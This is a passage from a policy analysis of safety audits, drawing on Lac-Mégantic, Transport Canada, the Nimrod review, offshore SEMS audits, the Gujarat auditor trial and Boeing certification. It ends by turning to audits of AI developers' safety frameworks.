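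Grading a company's maturity on a scale leaves more room for judgement, but its reliability is uncertain. O'Duffy and colleagues cite a review which found that the results of safety culture maturity models may not be repeatable over time. Kuusisto's own method was a compromise that specified what assessors should consider without fixing an answer for each grade. At the plastics company, staff with no training in the method reached fair to moderate agreement with him.

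Inspectors also face different pressure when their scores have public consequences. After King County began displaying ratings at restaurants, its inspectors cited fewer critical violations. To check whether the kitchens had become safer, the county had a separate team observe food handling without giving the restaurants a report. Eighteen months into the phased introduction, Ho and Elias found no appreciable reduction in the risks this team observed, or in illness. They conclude that the rating system made inspectors less strict. Even inspectors with the same criteria and training can all become more lenient when a bad score would hurt the business.

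Disagreement between inspectors limits how accurate audits can be, because two inspectors who give opposite answers to the same question can't both be right. Inspectors can also agree and both be wrong. The plastics company in Kuusisto's study did not carry out regular risk assessments, and workers were slipping on unswept plastic grains. Yet three of the five assessors, all company employees, found nothing wrong with how the company analysed its hazards.

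## Can a company pass its audits and still be unsafe?

Canada has required its federal railways to run safety management systems since 2001. In July 2013, a runaway oil train killed 47 people in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. The railway had a safety management system on paper, and Transport Canada, the regulator, had audited it. Accident investigators, government auditors and members of parliament have since examined Transport Canada's audits many times, so the public record is unusually detailed about what the audits covered and missed.

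### The runaway at Lac-Mégantic

On the evening of 5 July 2013, an engineer working alone for the Montreal, Maine & Atlantic Railway (MMA) parked a train on a slope at Nantes, about seven miles from Lac-Mégantic. Its 72 tank cars carried 7.7 million litres of crude oil. Railway rules required the hand brakes to be able to hold a parked train on their own, because air brakes stop working if the air leaks out, and the engineer had to test that they could. He applied hand brakes on the five locomotives and two other cars, but left the locomotives' air brakes on during the test. The train did not move, but the test could not show whether the hand brakes alone would hold it.

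Later that night, the lead locomotive caught fire. Eight months earlier, MMA's repair shop had fixed its engine with an epoxy-like material that was too weak for the job. Firefighters shut the locomotive down, in line with the railway's instructions. Without a running engine, the air brakes slowly lost pressure. Just before 1 a.m., the train began to roll. It reached 65 miles per hour and derailed near the centre of the town.

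The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Lac-Mégantic runaway train and derailment investigation summary* estimates that the train needed at least 17 hand brakes, possibly as many as 26. MMA's rules set a minimum of nine for a train of that length. An engineer who applied nine would have met the company's minimum, and only a proper test would have shown that nine were too few.

Transport Canada's mechanical inspection of the tank cars that morning had found minor defects on two of them, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Railway Investigation Report R13D0054*. But the investigators also concluded that MMA did not train, test or supervise its employees well enough, particularly in the use of hand brakes, which an inspection of the tank cars could not have revealed.

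Montreal, Maine & Atlantic Railway (MMA) wrote its safety management system in 2002 but did not begin to use it until 2010, the year Transport Canada's Quebec office first audited it. An earlier audit might have revealed that the system was not in use. The office already regarded MMA as a higher-risk company and inspected it more often than others. Inspectors kept finding problems with parked trains, training and track, which MMA usually corrected, but the same problems turned up at later inspections. The office did not always check whether MMA had dealt with the underlying cause, and headquarters in Ottawa did not know about these weaknesses in the office's oversight.

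When it recommended better audits, the Transportation Safety Board of Canada said that Transport Canada's audits should have uncovered MMA's failure to analyse recurring problems. They did not, because they were too infrequent and too limited in scope, and the regulator did not follow up on their findings. In AJOT's *Canada didn't audit railway adequately before disaster*, Wendy Tadros, then the Board's chair, said the regulator had focused on whether railways had a safety management system, not on whether it worked.

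Lac-Mégantic is only partly a case of a company that satisfied its auditors and was still unsafe, because the regulator did not audit MMA's safety management system for eight years. The period after Transport Canada began to audit every railway is a better test.

### Audits before the accident

The Auditor General of Canada's staff finished auditing Transport Canada's oversight of railways on 28 June, eight days before the train derailed. Michael Ferguson, then Auditor General, stressed to members of parliament that his office had not investigated the accident or drawn a causal link between it and the regulator's work, according to the Standing Committee on Transport, Infrastructure and Communities' *Evidence* (2013).

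Transport Canada had planned to audit each of the 31 federal railways every three years. *Oversight of Rail Safety*, by the House of Commons Standing Committee on Public Accounts, reports that the department completed or nearly completed 14 audits in the three years to March 2012, 26 per cent of its own minimum. These covered about eight railways, not including VIA Rail, which carries about four million passengers a year. In testimony published by openparliament.ca, Auditor General Michael Ferguson said there would have been inspections of VIA Rail.

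A senior official told members of parliament that Transport Canada had probably planned more audits than were needed. Ferguson answered that his staff had seen no analysis to support this, although the department had had many opportunities to provide one. The department had about 110 inspectors, but only 10 were qualified to audit. In 2009, it had estimated that it needed 20.

The audit reports that Ferguson's staff reviewed also did not assess whether railways had put their safety management systems into practice effectively. Inspectors recorded defects in equipment and operations but usually did not ask whether a weakness in the railway's management had caused them.

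Transport Canada's deputy minister acknowledged that the shortfall in audits was "not acceptable". His director general of rail safety thought that a three-year audit cycle had been ambitious, and said the department planned to audit every five years instead and rely on inspections in between. More auditors would not have solved the whole problem, though. Kathy Fox, a later chair of the Transportation Safety Board, said that its investigations had found more fault with how Transport Canada carried out oversight than with the number of inspectors. In testimony published by openparliament.ca, she described cases in rail, air and marine transport where the regulator inspected companies but didn't notice unsafe practices.

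### From four audits a year to 25

After Lac-Mégantic, the Board recommended that Transport Canada audit railways "in sufficient depth and frequency to confirm that the required processes are effective". Transport Canada accepted the recommendation. It brought in new regulations in 2015, hired more auditors, and wrote them a manual and a training course. In a 2021 briefing, it said its audits had increased from an average of four a year in 2013 to 25.

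The Transportation Safety Board of Canada has published the yearly counts that Transport Canada sent it. The table combines them with figures from the Auditor General and the current oversight plan.

| Fiscal year | Audits | What they covered |
|---|---|---|
| 2009–10 to 2011–12 | 14 in three years | Selected parts of a few railways' systems |
| 2016–17 | 26 | Compliance with the 2015 regulations |
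| 2017–18 | 27 | The same |
| 2019–20 | 19 | The same |
| 2020–21 | 23 | Nine general audits and 14 on particular topics, such as track |
| 2021–22 | 20 | 14 general audits, two on effectiveness and four follow-ups |
| 2025–26 | 12 planned | Includes effectiveness, measured by indicators |

The counts are not strictly comparable. Transport Canada defines a "comprehensive" audit as one that covers some or all of a railway's processes, and at the larger railways its auditors examined two to four of the required processes each year. The department also reclassified four of its 2016–17 audits from "targeted" to "comprehensive" after finding that staff had interpreted the two terms differently.

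These audits covered more than manuals. To examine how a railway handled hazard reports, for example, auditors first looked for a written process, then interviewed employees to confirm that they knew they could report hazards and that the company had to address them. On the aviation scale, these checks would justify rating the process as Present and provide some evidence that it was Operating. They would not show whether the railway removed the reported hazards.

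The audits changed what companies had in place. In 2019, Transport Canada said it was finding fewer required processes missing, and more processes that existed but were not fully implemented or effective. It took this as a sign that the railways were becoming familiar with the rules. But a railway that has written all its procedures and does not fully use them is in much the same position as MMA was in 2013.

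In a 2021 follow-up audit, the Auditor General of Canada found real progress on one of the earlier criticisms. In a sample of 66 inspections that called for follow-up, Transport Canada had confirmed the railway's corrective action in 61, and the other five concerned minor matters such as overgrown shrubs near crossings. The rail safety programme had 149 full-time staff and a budget of $24.2 million to oversee 75 railways. In 2019–20, its staff completed 40,530 inspections.

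The audits of management systems had improved much less. They still tested only whether railways complied with the regulations, although reports since 2007 had repeatedly recommended that the department assess how well the systems worked. Auditors had used the standard checklist in only six of the 24 audits the Auditor General sampled. The department took an average of 169 days to review a railway's planned corrections after an audit, compared with 45 days after an inspection. The problems found in audits were often more complex, but a weakness could remain for months before the department said whether the proposed remedy was good enough.

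Transport Canada also didn't use its audit results when planning where to send inspectors. One audit, for example, found that a railway had no procedures or records to show that its employees had the skills their jobs required. That was an obvious reason to send inspectors to watch those employees work.

The Auditor General also concluded that Transport Canada could not show whether its oversight had made railways safer. The department tracked accidents and deaths, but these also depend on traffic, technology and what drivers do at crossings. Canada had 1,245 rail accidents in 2019, 17 per cent more than the average for the previous ten years, while traffic was growing. Nobody could tell from these figures whether doing 25 audits a year had achieved more than doing four.

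### Auditing effectiveness, 2022 to 2026

In March 2022, Transport Canada completed its first two audits of effectiveness. The audits covered two national railways and one recurring type of incident, in which a train moves beyond the track it has permission to use. Inspectors seldom see this happen, so they depend on the railway to detect and investigate it.

The companies' staff did not have adequate direction for investigating the incidents, and the companies did not carry out effective, continuous analysis of them. Neither company evaluated whether its procedures worked or had developed criteria for doing so. Both had already been through compliance audits, since Transport Canada had audited every large railway at least once by early 2019. They had the processes that the regulations required, but these did little to reduce a known danger.

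Transport Canada says the performance indicators that auditors have used since April 2022 are now mandatory audit criteria. In an example it gave the Transportation Safety Board of Canada, a railway's process for complying with safety rules is effective if employees know the rules and how to follow them, and if the company finds out when someone breaks a rule, looks for the root cause, and takes suitable measures.

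At MMA, auditors using this approach would have asked engineers to show how they tested hand brakes, then asked managers how they would know if someone did the test wrongly on a hillside at 11 p.m. The auditors could not have answered either question from the company's rulebook. But Transport Canada gave the indicators to the railways, so the railways can prepare evidence to match, as companies can with any published criteria.

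Transport Canada planned 37,185 oversight activities for 2025–26, of which 12 were audits. If there are still about 75 railways, auditing each one every five years would take 15 audits a year. The department is reviewing the audit programme to streamline it. It has also stopped a series of audits on hours of work and rest, because it concluded from earlier ones that more would be of limited value.

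In January 2026, Transport Canada sent the Board its latest response to the 2014 recommendation. It described a new kind of inspection that would examine management systems between audits, in addition to the revised regulations and the new method for rating effectiveness. In March, the Board rated the response "Unsatisfactory" because the new tools were still under development and the department had not shown how it would use them or how they would make railways measurably safer. The department had also given few details of what the new regulations would cover, when they would be ready or how it would judge whether they worked. The Board's investigators were also still finding railways whose safety management systems were not effective.

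The Board's record contains no reply to the rating. The Board rated the department's responses "Satisfactory Intent" in every review from March 2015 to March 2025. In effect, it was giving credit for plans, the same mistake it had criticised Transport Canada for making with railways. In 2025 it warned that further delay could lower the rating.

The Railway Association of Canada, which represents the companies, told the Board in February 2026 that more audits did not mean better ones, and that those it had seen gave railways no additional insight into safety. It also pointed out that accidents per ton-mile of freight had fallen 16 per cent since 2015, and credited investment and a commitment to safety culture. This is a fair point against counting audits, but the accident rate mostly reflects frequent, small accidents, so it is a poor measure of whether a company is controlling the risk of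 another Lac-Mégantic.

A company can comply with safety management rules and still be unsafe. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Safety management* (2025) reports that in five years the Board investigated nine occurrences on vessels whose safety management systems met the international code but had failed to identify, assess or reduce hazards. These cases don't show how often this happens, because investigators rarely examine ships that have had no accident. The report also lists findings about safety management in 37 rail investigations since 2010, but these are less direct evidence.

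Transport Canada's checks of ordinary compliance also have gaps. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Regulatory Surveillance* (2025), Transport Canada does not verify whether railways follow the medical rules for engineers and conductors.

### Checking paper instead of work

MMA's written rules clearly prohibited crews from relying on air brakes to hold a parked train. An auditor who compared those rules with the federal ones would have found them largely in order. The auditor would have had to watch engineers park trains at Nantes in the evening to learn what they did. The investigators found wide gaps like this between MMA's operating instructions and its daily work.

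Auditors have practical reasons to rely on documents. Records are available during office hours and can be copied into a file as evidence, and two auditors will usually agree about what they contain. The work itself is harder to check because it also happens at night, in bad weather and in several places at once, and people do it more carefully when an auditor is watching.

Michael Power, a professor of accounting, gave the classic account of this problem in *The Audit Society* (1997). He argued that organisations have to make themselves auditable by producing records that an outsider can check. The auditor then examines the system of control more than the activity itself. Power described two ways this can go wrong. In "decoupling", a company sets up a department that keeps the auditors satisfied while everyone else works as before. In "colonisation", people start to organise their work around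 whatever the auditors measure.

A railway could have either problem. If a compliance officer completes the risk assessments and the train crews never see them, the system is decoupled. If supervisors fill in observation forms because auditors count them, and so have less time to watch crews, the audit has colonised the work. Auditors can detect decoupling by talking to crews, but more auditing is likely to make colonisation worse.

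Power's book is a general argument about society, drawn largely from finance and public services, and it does not measure how often audits fail. He wrote it when auditing was spreading quickly through British public life. It is more useful as a guide to what to look for than as evidence that safety audits don't work.

### Correcting documents instead of causes

An audit finding usually leads to a corrective action, and the easiest one is to change a document. *Audit masquerade* (Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae, 2024) analyzes several hundred corrective actions from safety audits. Most dealt with paperwork and other parts of the management system, and few dealt directly with physical hazards. The paper argues that audits of this kind do more to reassure people than to fix serious safety problems.

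Transport Canada's own examples are similar. When it described to the Board what railways had done in response to 126 audits, it listed five kinds of correction:

- updating the list of rules that applied to the company
- setting up a process to verify compliance with them
- identifying a process for analysing trends in hazards
- writing a procedure for risk assessments
- telling staff how the company took account of fatigue in their schedules

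A railway could take nearly all of these actions without changing how anyone parks a train. Some may still be worth taking, since a company that doesn't know which rules apply to it will probably break some. Correcting a document can also remove a danger, for example when an operating procedure gives the wrong pressure limit. Hutchinson and colleagues classified the actions companies agreed to take, but that classification can't show how many accidents followed or how many the actions prevented.

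If an auditor had watched an MMA engineer run the brake test with the air brakes on, the company could have closed the finding by reissuing the instruction and having every engineer sign for it. Fixing the cause would have required managers to find out why engineers did the test that way. They might have been short of time, badly taught or never checked. Supervisors would then have had to turn up unannounced at parked trains and repeat the test. These visits would have taken months and might have revealed more problems, whereas the signatures could have been collected in a week and easily verified by an auditor.

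### Reassurance from a clean report

A clean audit report can make an unsafe company more dangerous if managers relax because of it. The company can also cite its certificate as evidence of safety, which an unaudited company cannot do.

In September 2006, a British military surveillance aircraft called a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had most likely escaped and ignited on a hot pipe. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently completed a safety case for the Nimrod, a written argument that it was safe enough to fly. The Ministry of Defence had accepted the argument, and an independent adviser had supported it.

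*The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft had become a paperwork exercise. The people responsible for it assumed from the beginning that the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for more than 30 years. BAE Systems left about 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and another 30 per cent "unclassified", but the Ministry of Defence believed the work was finished. The review concluded that a careful safety case would have exposed the fire risk and that the crew need not have died.

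Although a safety case is not an audit, this failure is relevant to auditors because several organisations helped check the safety case, and each could be reassured by the others' involvement. The ministry had a contractor that knew the aircraft, the contractor had a customer that would review its work, and both had an independent adviser. Haddon-Cave wanted shorter safety cases, written by people who knew the equipment and focused on the main risks, but did not recommend abolishing them.

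In January 2021, Canada's railway association told the Transportation Safety Board that Transport Canada's audits were "generally confirming" that companies' processes were effective. The next month, the Auditor General reported that the audits had not assessed whether the processes were effective, but the association repeated its statement that November.

How much a clean report should reassure anyone depends on how often an unsafe company would also get one. Let s be the share of companies whose systems don't work. Let a be the chance that such a company passes the audit, and b the chance that a company with a working system passes. Among the companies that pass, the share whose systems don't work is:

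(s × a) / (s × a + (1 − s) × b)

Suppose that 20 per cent of companies have safety systems that don't work, and that 95 per cent of the others pass their audits. If auditors look only at documents, a company with a bad system might still have an 80 per cent chance of passing. About 17 per cent of the companies that pass would then have bad systems, only slightly less than the 20 per cent among all companies. If auditors also watch people work, and this cuts a bad company's chance of passing to 30 per cent, only about 7 per cent of the companies that pass would have bad systems. These numbers are invented, and no regulator seems to know the real ones. But with pass rates like these, passing a document audit would justify only a small increase in confidence, and a manager who cut back on supervision because of it would probably make the company less safe.

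### Evidence that checking helps

The best evidence that regulators should still check companies comes from workplace inspections. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces in hazardous industries that California's workplace safety agency had chosen at random and inspected with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen.

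Injuries fell by 9.4 per cent at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26 per cent. The economists found no sign that inspections reduced employment or sales, or put companies out of business. They counted injuries from workers' compensation claims, which are harder for an employer to adjust after an inspection than its own injury log. In later work on national inspections, the same three economists estimated reductions of 9 and 4 per cent, so the true effect may be smaller than the California figure.

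The study tested inspections. California's safety rules require a written injury-prevention programme, and an inspector could ask to see it, but the study can't separate the effect of checking the programme from the effect of finding a hazard such as an unguarded saw. As in the national study, the injuries were mostly common ones, so the result is weak evidence about disasters.

During the 1990s, 14 American states, including Massachusetts, had laws that required manufacturing plants to plan how they would reduce toxic pollution. In *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?*, Bennear (2007) used data on about 31,000 plants to compare changes in toxic releases at plants covered by these laws with changes at plants elsewhere.

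Plants under the planning laws cut their releases of toxic chemicals by about 30 per cent more than other plants. They were also more likely to report changes that prevented pollution at its source. Bennear could detect the effect for only about six years after a state adopted its law. This may be because planning led companies to savings they had overlooked, and they stopped making changes when the remaining options cost more than they were worth.

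The states that passed these laws may have differed from other states in other ways, such as how much their residents cared about pollution. The plants also reported their own releases, and the federal inventory left out plants that handled less than a set amount of a chemical. A plant could therefore seem to improve by dropping below that threshold, though Bennear checked for this. Her results support the planning requirement, but they don't show whether auditing the plans added anything.

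Accident totals from Canadian aviation are weak evidence that requiring safety management systems makes operators safer. From 2010 to June 2025, the Transportation Safety Board of Canada counted 90 accidents and 13 deaths among commercial operators that must have such a system. Among those that don't have to, excluding flying schools, it counted 766 accidents and 221 deaths. But the requirement applies to airlines, while most of the others are small operators, including air taxis and companies that do aerial work. The totals also don't account for how many flights each group made. Airlines would very likely have the better record even without the requirement.

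Neither Levine and colleagues nor Bennear tested audits of management systems. A regulator could test them by choosing at random which companies to audit first and comparing those companies with the ones still waiting. Transport Canada would have trouble learning much about disasters this way because there are only about 75 railways and very few major accidents. It could instead count more frequent events, such as trains going beyond the point they are authorized to reach, or send supervisors to test the hand brakes on parked trains before and after the audits.

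## Can private auditors do the checking?

Because regulators are short of trained staff, many rely on third-party auditors, which are separate from both the company and the regulator. The company usually chooses and pays the auditor, so the auditor's income depends on the company it is judging.

### Why regulators delegate

An audit firm can match industry pay for engineers, which a government agency often can't. It can also move staff between clients as the workload changes. The audited company pays for the audit, which helps a regulator with a tight budget.

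The number of audits is a weaker reason to use private auditors than it seems, at least offshore. BSEE (2024), the US offshore regulator, analysed 50 reports from audits that outside firms carried out between late 2020 and late 2023. If each audit had taken 1,000 hours, as OSHA's refinery inspections did, about ten full-time staff could have done them all in that time. Audits of the largest operators would take longer, but BSEE's bigger problem was a lack of skills. In 2021, the National Academies found that BSEE's inspectors had no training or certification as auditors of management systems.

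The conflict of interest comes down to what an auditor gains and loses by going easy on a client. Suppose a client is worth V in future profit, and an unfavourable report raises the chance of losing that client by q. Suppose also that a false report has a chance d of being exposed, and that exposure would cost the auditor L. An auditor who cares only about money will shade the report if:

q × V > d × L

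Suppose a client is worth $60,000 to its auditor, and the auditor has a 50 per cent chance (q) of losing that client if it reports honestly. Honesty then costs the auditor $30,000 on average. If a lying auditor has a 5 per cent chance of being exposed and losing $300,000, lying costs only $15,000 on average, so the auditor is better off lying. If the regulator rechecks enough work to raise the chance of exposure to 20 per cent, the average cost of lying rises to $60,000, which is more than the cost of honesty. The regulator could also take the choice of auditor away from the client, which would bring q close to zero.

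An auditor can please a client without lying, for example by interviewing fewer people. Fewer interviews cost less and reveal fewer problems, and the report can still be accurate about everything it covers.

### How offshore audits work

In April 2010, a blowout destroyed the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico and killed 11 people. The government had spent years encouraging operators to follow a voluntary safety management standard from the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's trade association. In 2009, the government proposed making four parts of the standard compulsory, according to BSEE's *Latest SEMs News*. Six months after the blowout, it made the whole standard compulsory.

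The 2010 rule let operators use their own qualified staff as auditors. A 2013 revision required them to use accredited outside firms, and this took effect in 2015. An audit now runs like this:

1. The operator hires an accredited firm and sends BSEE an audit plan at least 30 days beforehand. The firm must supply the lead auditor, but the operator's own staff can join the team.
2. The auditors assess all 17 elements of the management system and visit at least 15 per cent of the operator's facilities, with a minimum of one.
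3. Within 60 days of the audit, the operator sends BSEE a report of the findings.
4. The operator also sends a corrective action plan for BSEE to review.

If BSEE has concerns about an operator, it can order an extra audit at the operator's expense or carry one out itself. It can also impose penalties or begin proceedings to disqualify the operator.

The original SEMS rule, reproduced in the National Academies' *Role of BSEE in Evaluating SEMS Programs* (2012), required operators to have the auditor submit the audit report within 30 days. The current rule, quoted in BSEE's guidance, requires the operator to submit it and allows 60 days. This gives the operator more opportunity to argue over the report's wording before the regulator sees it.

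The Center for Offshore Safety, which belongs to API, accredits the audit firms with BSEE's approval. It also writes guidance on audits and helps operators run their management systems. It knows the industry well, but its position is awkward because it may have to discipline an auditor for being too lenient with an oil company.

BSEE still inspects equipment itself, at 1,700 to 1,800 facilities a year, but its inspectors see little of the management system. For example, operators must analyse the hazards of routine jobs and explain them to the crew, but the inspector's evidence for this is a signed form on the platform. The form doesn't show whether the crew understood the hazards.

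### What the National Academies recommended

The National Academies' *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Offshore Safety and Environmental Management Systems* (2012) favoured internal audits, provided the audit team was independent of the operation under review. The committee argued that insiders know where to look, and that managers take more responsibility for an audit their own company conducts. One company's representative said that his firm would treat a compulsory outside audit as a requirement in addition to its own audit. For operators too small to form an independent team, the committee recommended outside auditors, joined by at least one person from the company.

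The committee relied largely on its members' experience of audits. Its argument is also stronger on how a company learns than on what a regulator can believe, because an internal team may be more open with its managers than with the government.

The committee wanted BSEE to "audit the quality of an operator's audits" by checking documents and repeating some audits with its own accredited staff. It also wanted a way for workers to report anonymously. At the time, BSEE planned to hire and train qualified auditors in its regional offices.

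BSEE chose outside auditors instead but did little of the rechecking. By 2021, it had carried out only "a handful" of its own audits, according to the National Academies. Inspections and audits were run separately, and inspectors weren't familiar with each operator's management system. The 2021 committee recommended bringing the two programmes together so that the findings of each could inform the other. It also suggested using audit findings consistently across BSEE's regions and auditing new operators before they start work.

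Both committees compared BSEE with regulators abroad. In Britain and Norway, the regulator's own staff know each operator's management system and consider it when they inspect a platform. The US Coast Guard similarly trains marine inspectors to meet the international qualifications for auditors of ship safety management.

BSEE has been stricter about the independence of its own staff than about that of the auditors. In 2012, its inspectors generally could not fly in an operator's helicopter or eat the operator's food offshore, because this might look like a conflict of interest. The 2012 committee thought the rule might do more harm than good, since inspectors who travel and eat with a crew hear more about how the crew works.

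### Four rounds of offshore audits

BSEE reported that 72 of the 84 operators that had to complete an audit by November 2013 did so. The first reports varied so much in format and approach that the agency could not usefully compare them. BSEE also reported in its *SEMS Program Summary* (2014) that some operators feared any failing an auditor found would count against them. These operators have a reason to prefer a less thorough auditor.

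Accredited auditors found real weaknesses. In a review of audits at 41 operators from 2016 to 2019, BSEE listed the lack of a design basis for pressure-relief systems among the most common findings. Without a design basis, it is hard to check whether a relief valve is big enough. According to BSEE's *SEMS successes, challenges and recommendations*, operators with older facilities near the shore had more deficiencies than those in deep water in the third round of audits, from 2017 to 2020, which suggests that auditors were not giving every operator the same report.

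In the fourth round, BSEE found that auditors rarely examined some well operations, such as sealing off old wells, although the rule covers them. The typical drilling rig had not been audited for several years, if ever. This is partly because of the 15 per cent minimum. An operator that visited the minimum each time and never repeated a platform would take about 20 years to audit all its platforms.

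Most deficiencies in the fourth round were in four elements: hazard analysis, operating procedures, equipment maintenance, and safe work practices, which include managing contractors. Deepwater operators also had many deficiencies in management of change. The pattern was much the same in earlier rounds, and BSEE called progress "stalled", although results for the other 12 elements had improved.

Many corrective actions were superficial, such as amending a document or restocking protective equipment. Operators rarely explained how they would make a correction last or apply it to their other platforms. In a few cases, the plan still didn't seem to deal with the problem after BSEE had asked for a better one. BSEE proposed requiring these explanations in future and warning managers that it could take enforcement action if they kept failing to correct a deficiency.

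These results don't show how much the auditors' dependence on their clients matters. The auditors reported many deficiencies, and much of the failure came afterwards, when operators chose weak remedies. But BSEE repeated so few audits that it can't know what the auditors missed or left out.

The effect on safety is also unclear. Injury and incident rates have generally fallen since 2010, but the improvement had levelled off by 2022. A 2023 report covered in World Oil's *Offshore oil and gas risk management improved, but still lacking* concluded that measures of safety were still not good enough to quantify the industry's overall risk.

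The rule still refers to the 2004 edition of API's standard, although API published a new one in 2019. BSEE's *Regulatory Agenda* (2025) lists a proposal to adopt the new edition and update the audit requirements. Another proposal on the list would make new offshore rules expire after five years unless the government renewed them, so the new audit requirements could be temporary.

### The Gujarat trial

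The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from a trial of pollution audits in Gujarat, India, which Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) report in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Factories there with a high potential to pollute must submit a yearly environmental audit to the state's pollution control board. Auditors needed the board's certification, but each factory chose and paid its own.

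The economists worked with the board and 473 factories over two years. They randomly selected about half the factories for a new system and left the rest under the old one. The new system changed four things:

- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, so they had no need to please the factory.
- Engineers from independent colleges revisited a random fifth of the readings and measured the same pollutant again.
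- In the second year, an auditor's pay also depended on how closely the original readings matched the repeat ones.

If an auditor falsified ten readings, the chance that the engineers would recheck at least one was about 89 per cent. Rechecking a minority of the work can therefore deter an auditor who lies regularly.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke. Repeat measurements put the true figure at 59 per cent. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, which suggests that auditors chose numbers that would pass.

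Auditors under the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a reading met the limit. This can't be only because more honest auditors joined, since auditors who worked under both systems at the same time were more truthful at the factories in the new one.

The factories also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group. This modest reduction came mainly from the worst polluters, which risked the most from an accurate report because the board reserved its harshest penalties, such as closure, for extreme violations. If the board had ignored the reports, more truthful auditing would probably have done little to reduce pollution.

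### Which changes made the difference?

The trial tested the changes as a package. No group of factories had random assignment without central payment, and none had rechecks without the other two. The results support the whole package but can't show how much random assignment or central payment would achieve alone.

The link between pay and accuracy is a partial exception because it began a year later. The economists found signs that reports became more accurate once it started. This is weaker evidence than the main result, since by then the auditors had also learned from a year of rechecks that the engineers did come back.

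In the old system, accreditation alone was not enough to ensure honest reporting. Every auditor had a certificate showing that they knew how to measure smoke, but many still reported false readings.

Gujarat's board added random assignment to its rules in 2015. Using the approach for safety management would be harder. An engineer can measure emissions from the same chimney a few weeks later and expect a similar figure, but two honest auditors can disagree about whether a hazard analysis is good enough. If a regulator docked auditors' pay whenever a second team disagreed with them, it would encourage them to guess what that team would say. But it could fairly penalise an auditor for reporting an interview that never took place, or a seal on a valve that had none.

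### Boeing and delegated certification

The FAA, the US aviation regulator, goes beyond using outsiders' reports and lets selected Boeing employees make some of its own decisions, such as whether a part of a design meets the rules. Under this arrangement, called delegated certification, Boeing pays the employees, but they represent the FAA when they do this work. Third-party auditors, by contrast, come from outside the company and give the regulator evidence rather than making decisions for it.

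In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed and killed 346 people after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing. Boeing made this critical software more powerful during development, and key FAA staff did not know how much it had changed. In 2020, Congress tightened the rules on delegation and ordered an expert review of Boeing and other manufacturers with delegated certification powers.

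The review panel reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised how it managed its delegated staff in ways that reduced the scope for interference, but that managers could still retaliate against them through salary and furlough decisions. In September 2025, the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for a series of violations. It alleged that one employee had pressed a delegated colleague to approve a 737 MAX to meet the delivery schedule, although the colleague had decided that the aircraft did not meet the standards.

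On 5 January 2024, a panel called a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX soon after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. Factory workers had opened the plug so that others could repair rivets, and the aircraft left without the four bolts that should have held the plug in place. Nobody had recorded the opening, so no inspector knew to check that the plug was secure.

FAA staff had issued the final certificate for every new 737 MAX since 2019, so they must have issued the one for the plane in this accident. The accident was therefore not strictly a failure of delegated certification. Taking this task back from Boeing did not prevent the accident, because FAA staff still depended on Boeing's factory records to know what needed checking.

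In its 2025 report on the accident, the National Transportation Safety Board blamed Boeing for inadequate training, guidance and oversight of its factory workers. It also criticised the FAA, whose audits and surveillance had not made Boeing fix repeated problems with how it removed parts and recorded the work. Mike Whitaker, then head of the FAA, told senators in 2024 that the agency had been "too hands-off" and had focused too much on paperwork. After the accident, FAA inspectors spent six weeks examining production of the 737 MAX. The New York Times reported that Boeing failed 33 of 89 product audits.

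The FAA then put more inspectors in the factories and limited how many 737 MAX aircraft Boeing could build. In September 2025, it let Boeing resume issuing some of the final certificates, with Boeing and FAA staff issuing them in alternate weeks. If the FAA regularly finds more defects in its weeks than Boeing's staff find in theirs, it will have reason to suspect that they are missing some.

### What makes an outside audit informative

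| | US offshore audits | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, new system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the auditor? | The operator, from accredited firms | The factory, from certified auditors | The researchers, at random |
| Who pays? | The operator | The factory | A central pool |
| Who rechecks the work? | BSEE, rarely | Hardly anyone | Independent engineers, for a fifth of readings |
| Who receives the report? | The operator, which sends it to BSEE | The factory and the board | The board |
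| What does a bad auditor risk? | Accreditation | Certification | Certification and, in the second year, pay |

A company can pay for its audit without choosing the auditor. A regulator could charge each company a fee, pool the fees and pay the auditors from the pool. The fee would need to cover a proper audit, because an underpaid auditor will spend less time on interviews and site visits.

Random assignment needs enough qualified auditors to choose from. If there are only two or three, as may be the case for audits of AI developers, most may already advise the companies they would audit. The regulator could instead appoint an auditor for a fixed term of several years and prohibit it from selling other services to the company. The company then couldn't dismiss the auditor over one bad report, although the auditor might still hope for consulting work later.

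A company will find it harder to soften an auditor's findings if the regulator receives the report at the same time as the company does. Publishing the report would let other people, such as workers who saw the equipment, check it against what they know. But managers might then speak less openly to the auditor, so a regulator could publish the findings and keep the interview notes confidential.

Penalties for bad auditors have to be ones a regulator will use. Withdrawing accreditation can destroy a firm, and a regulator with only three approved firms will hesitate to lose one. A smaller penalty, such as cutting the auditor's fee for each false entry found on a recheck, is easier to impose and gives the auditor a reason to be careful on every visit.

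## What must AI developers promise, and who may check it?

From January 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor will largely check whether the developer follows its own safety framework, so the audit's value will depend on what the developer promises in that framework.

### What a safety framework contains

Most frameworks connect four things: a level of capability that would make a model dangerous, tests of whether a model has reached that level, safeguards the developer must then have in place, and a procedure for deciding whether to go ahead.

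OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, a typical example, covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each risk has two thresholds, High and Critical. For weapons, a model reaches High if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training create a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one.

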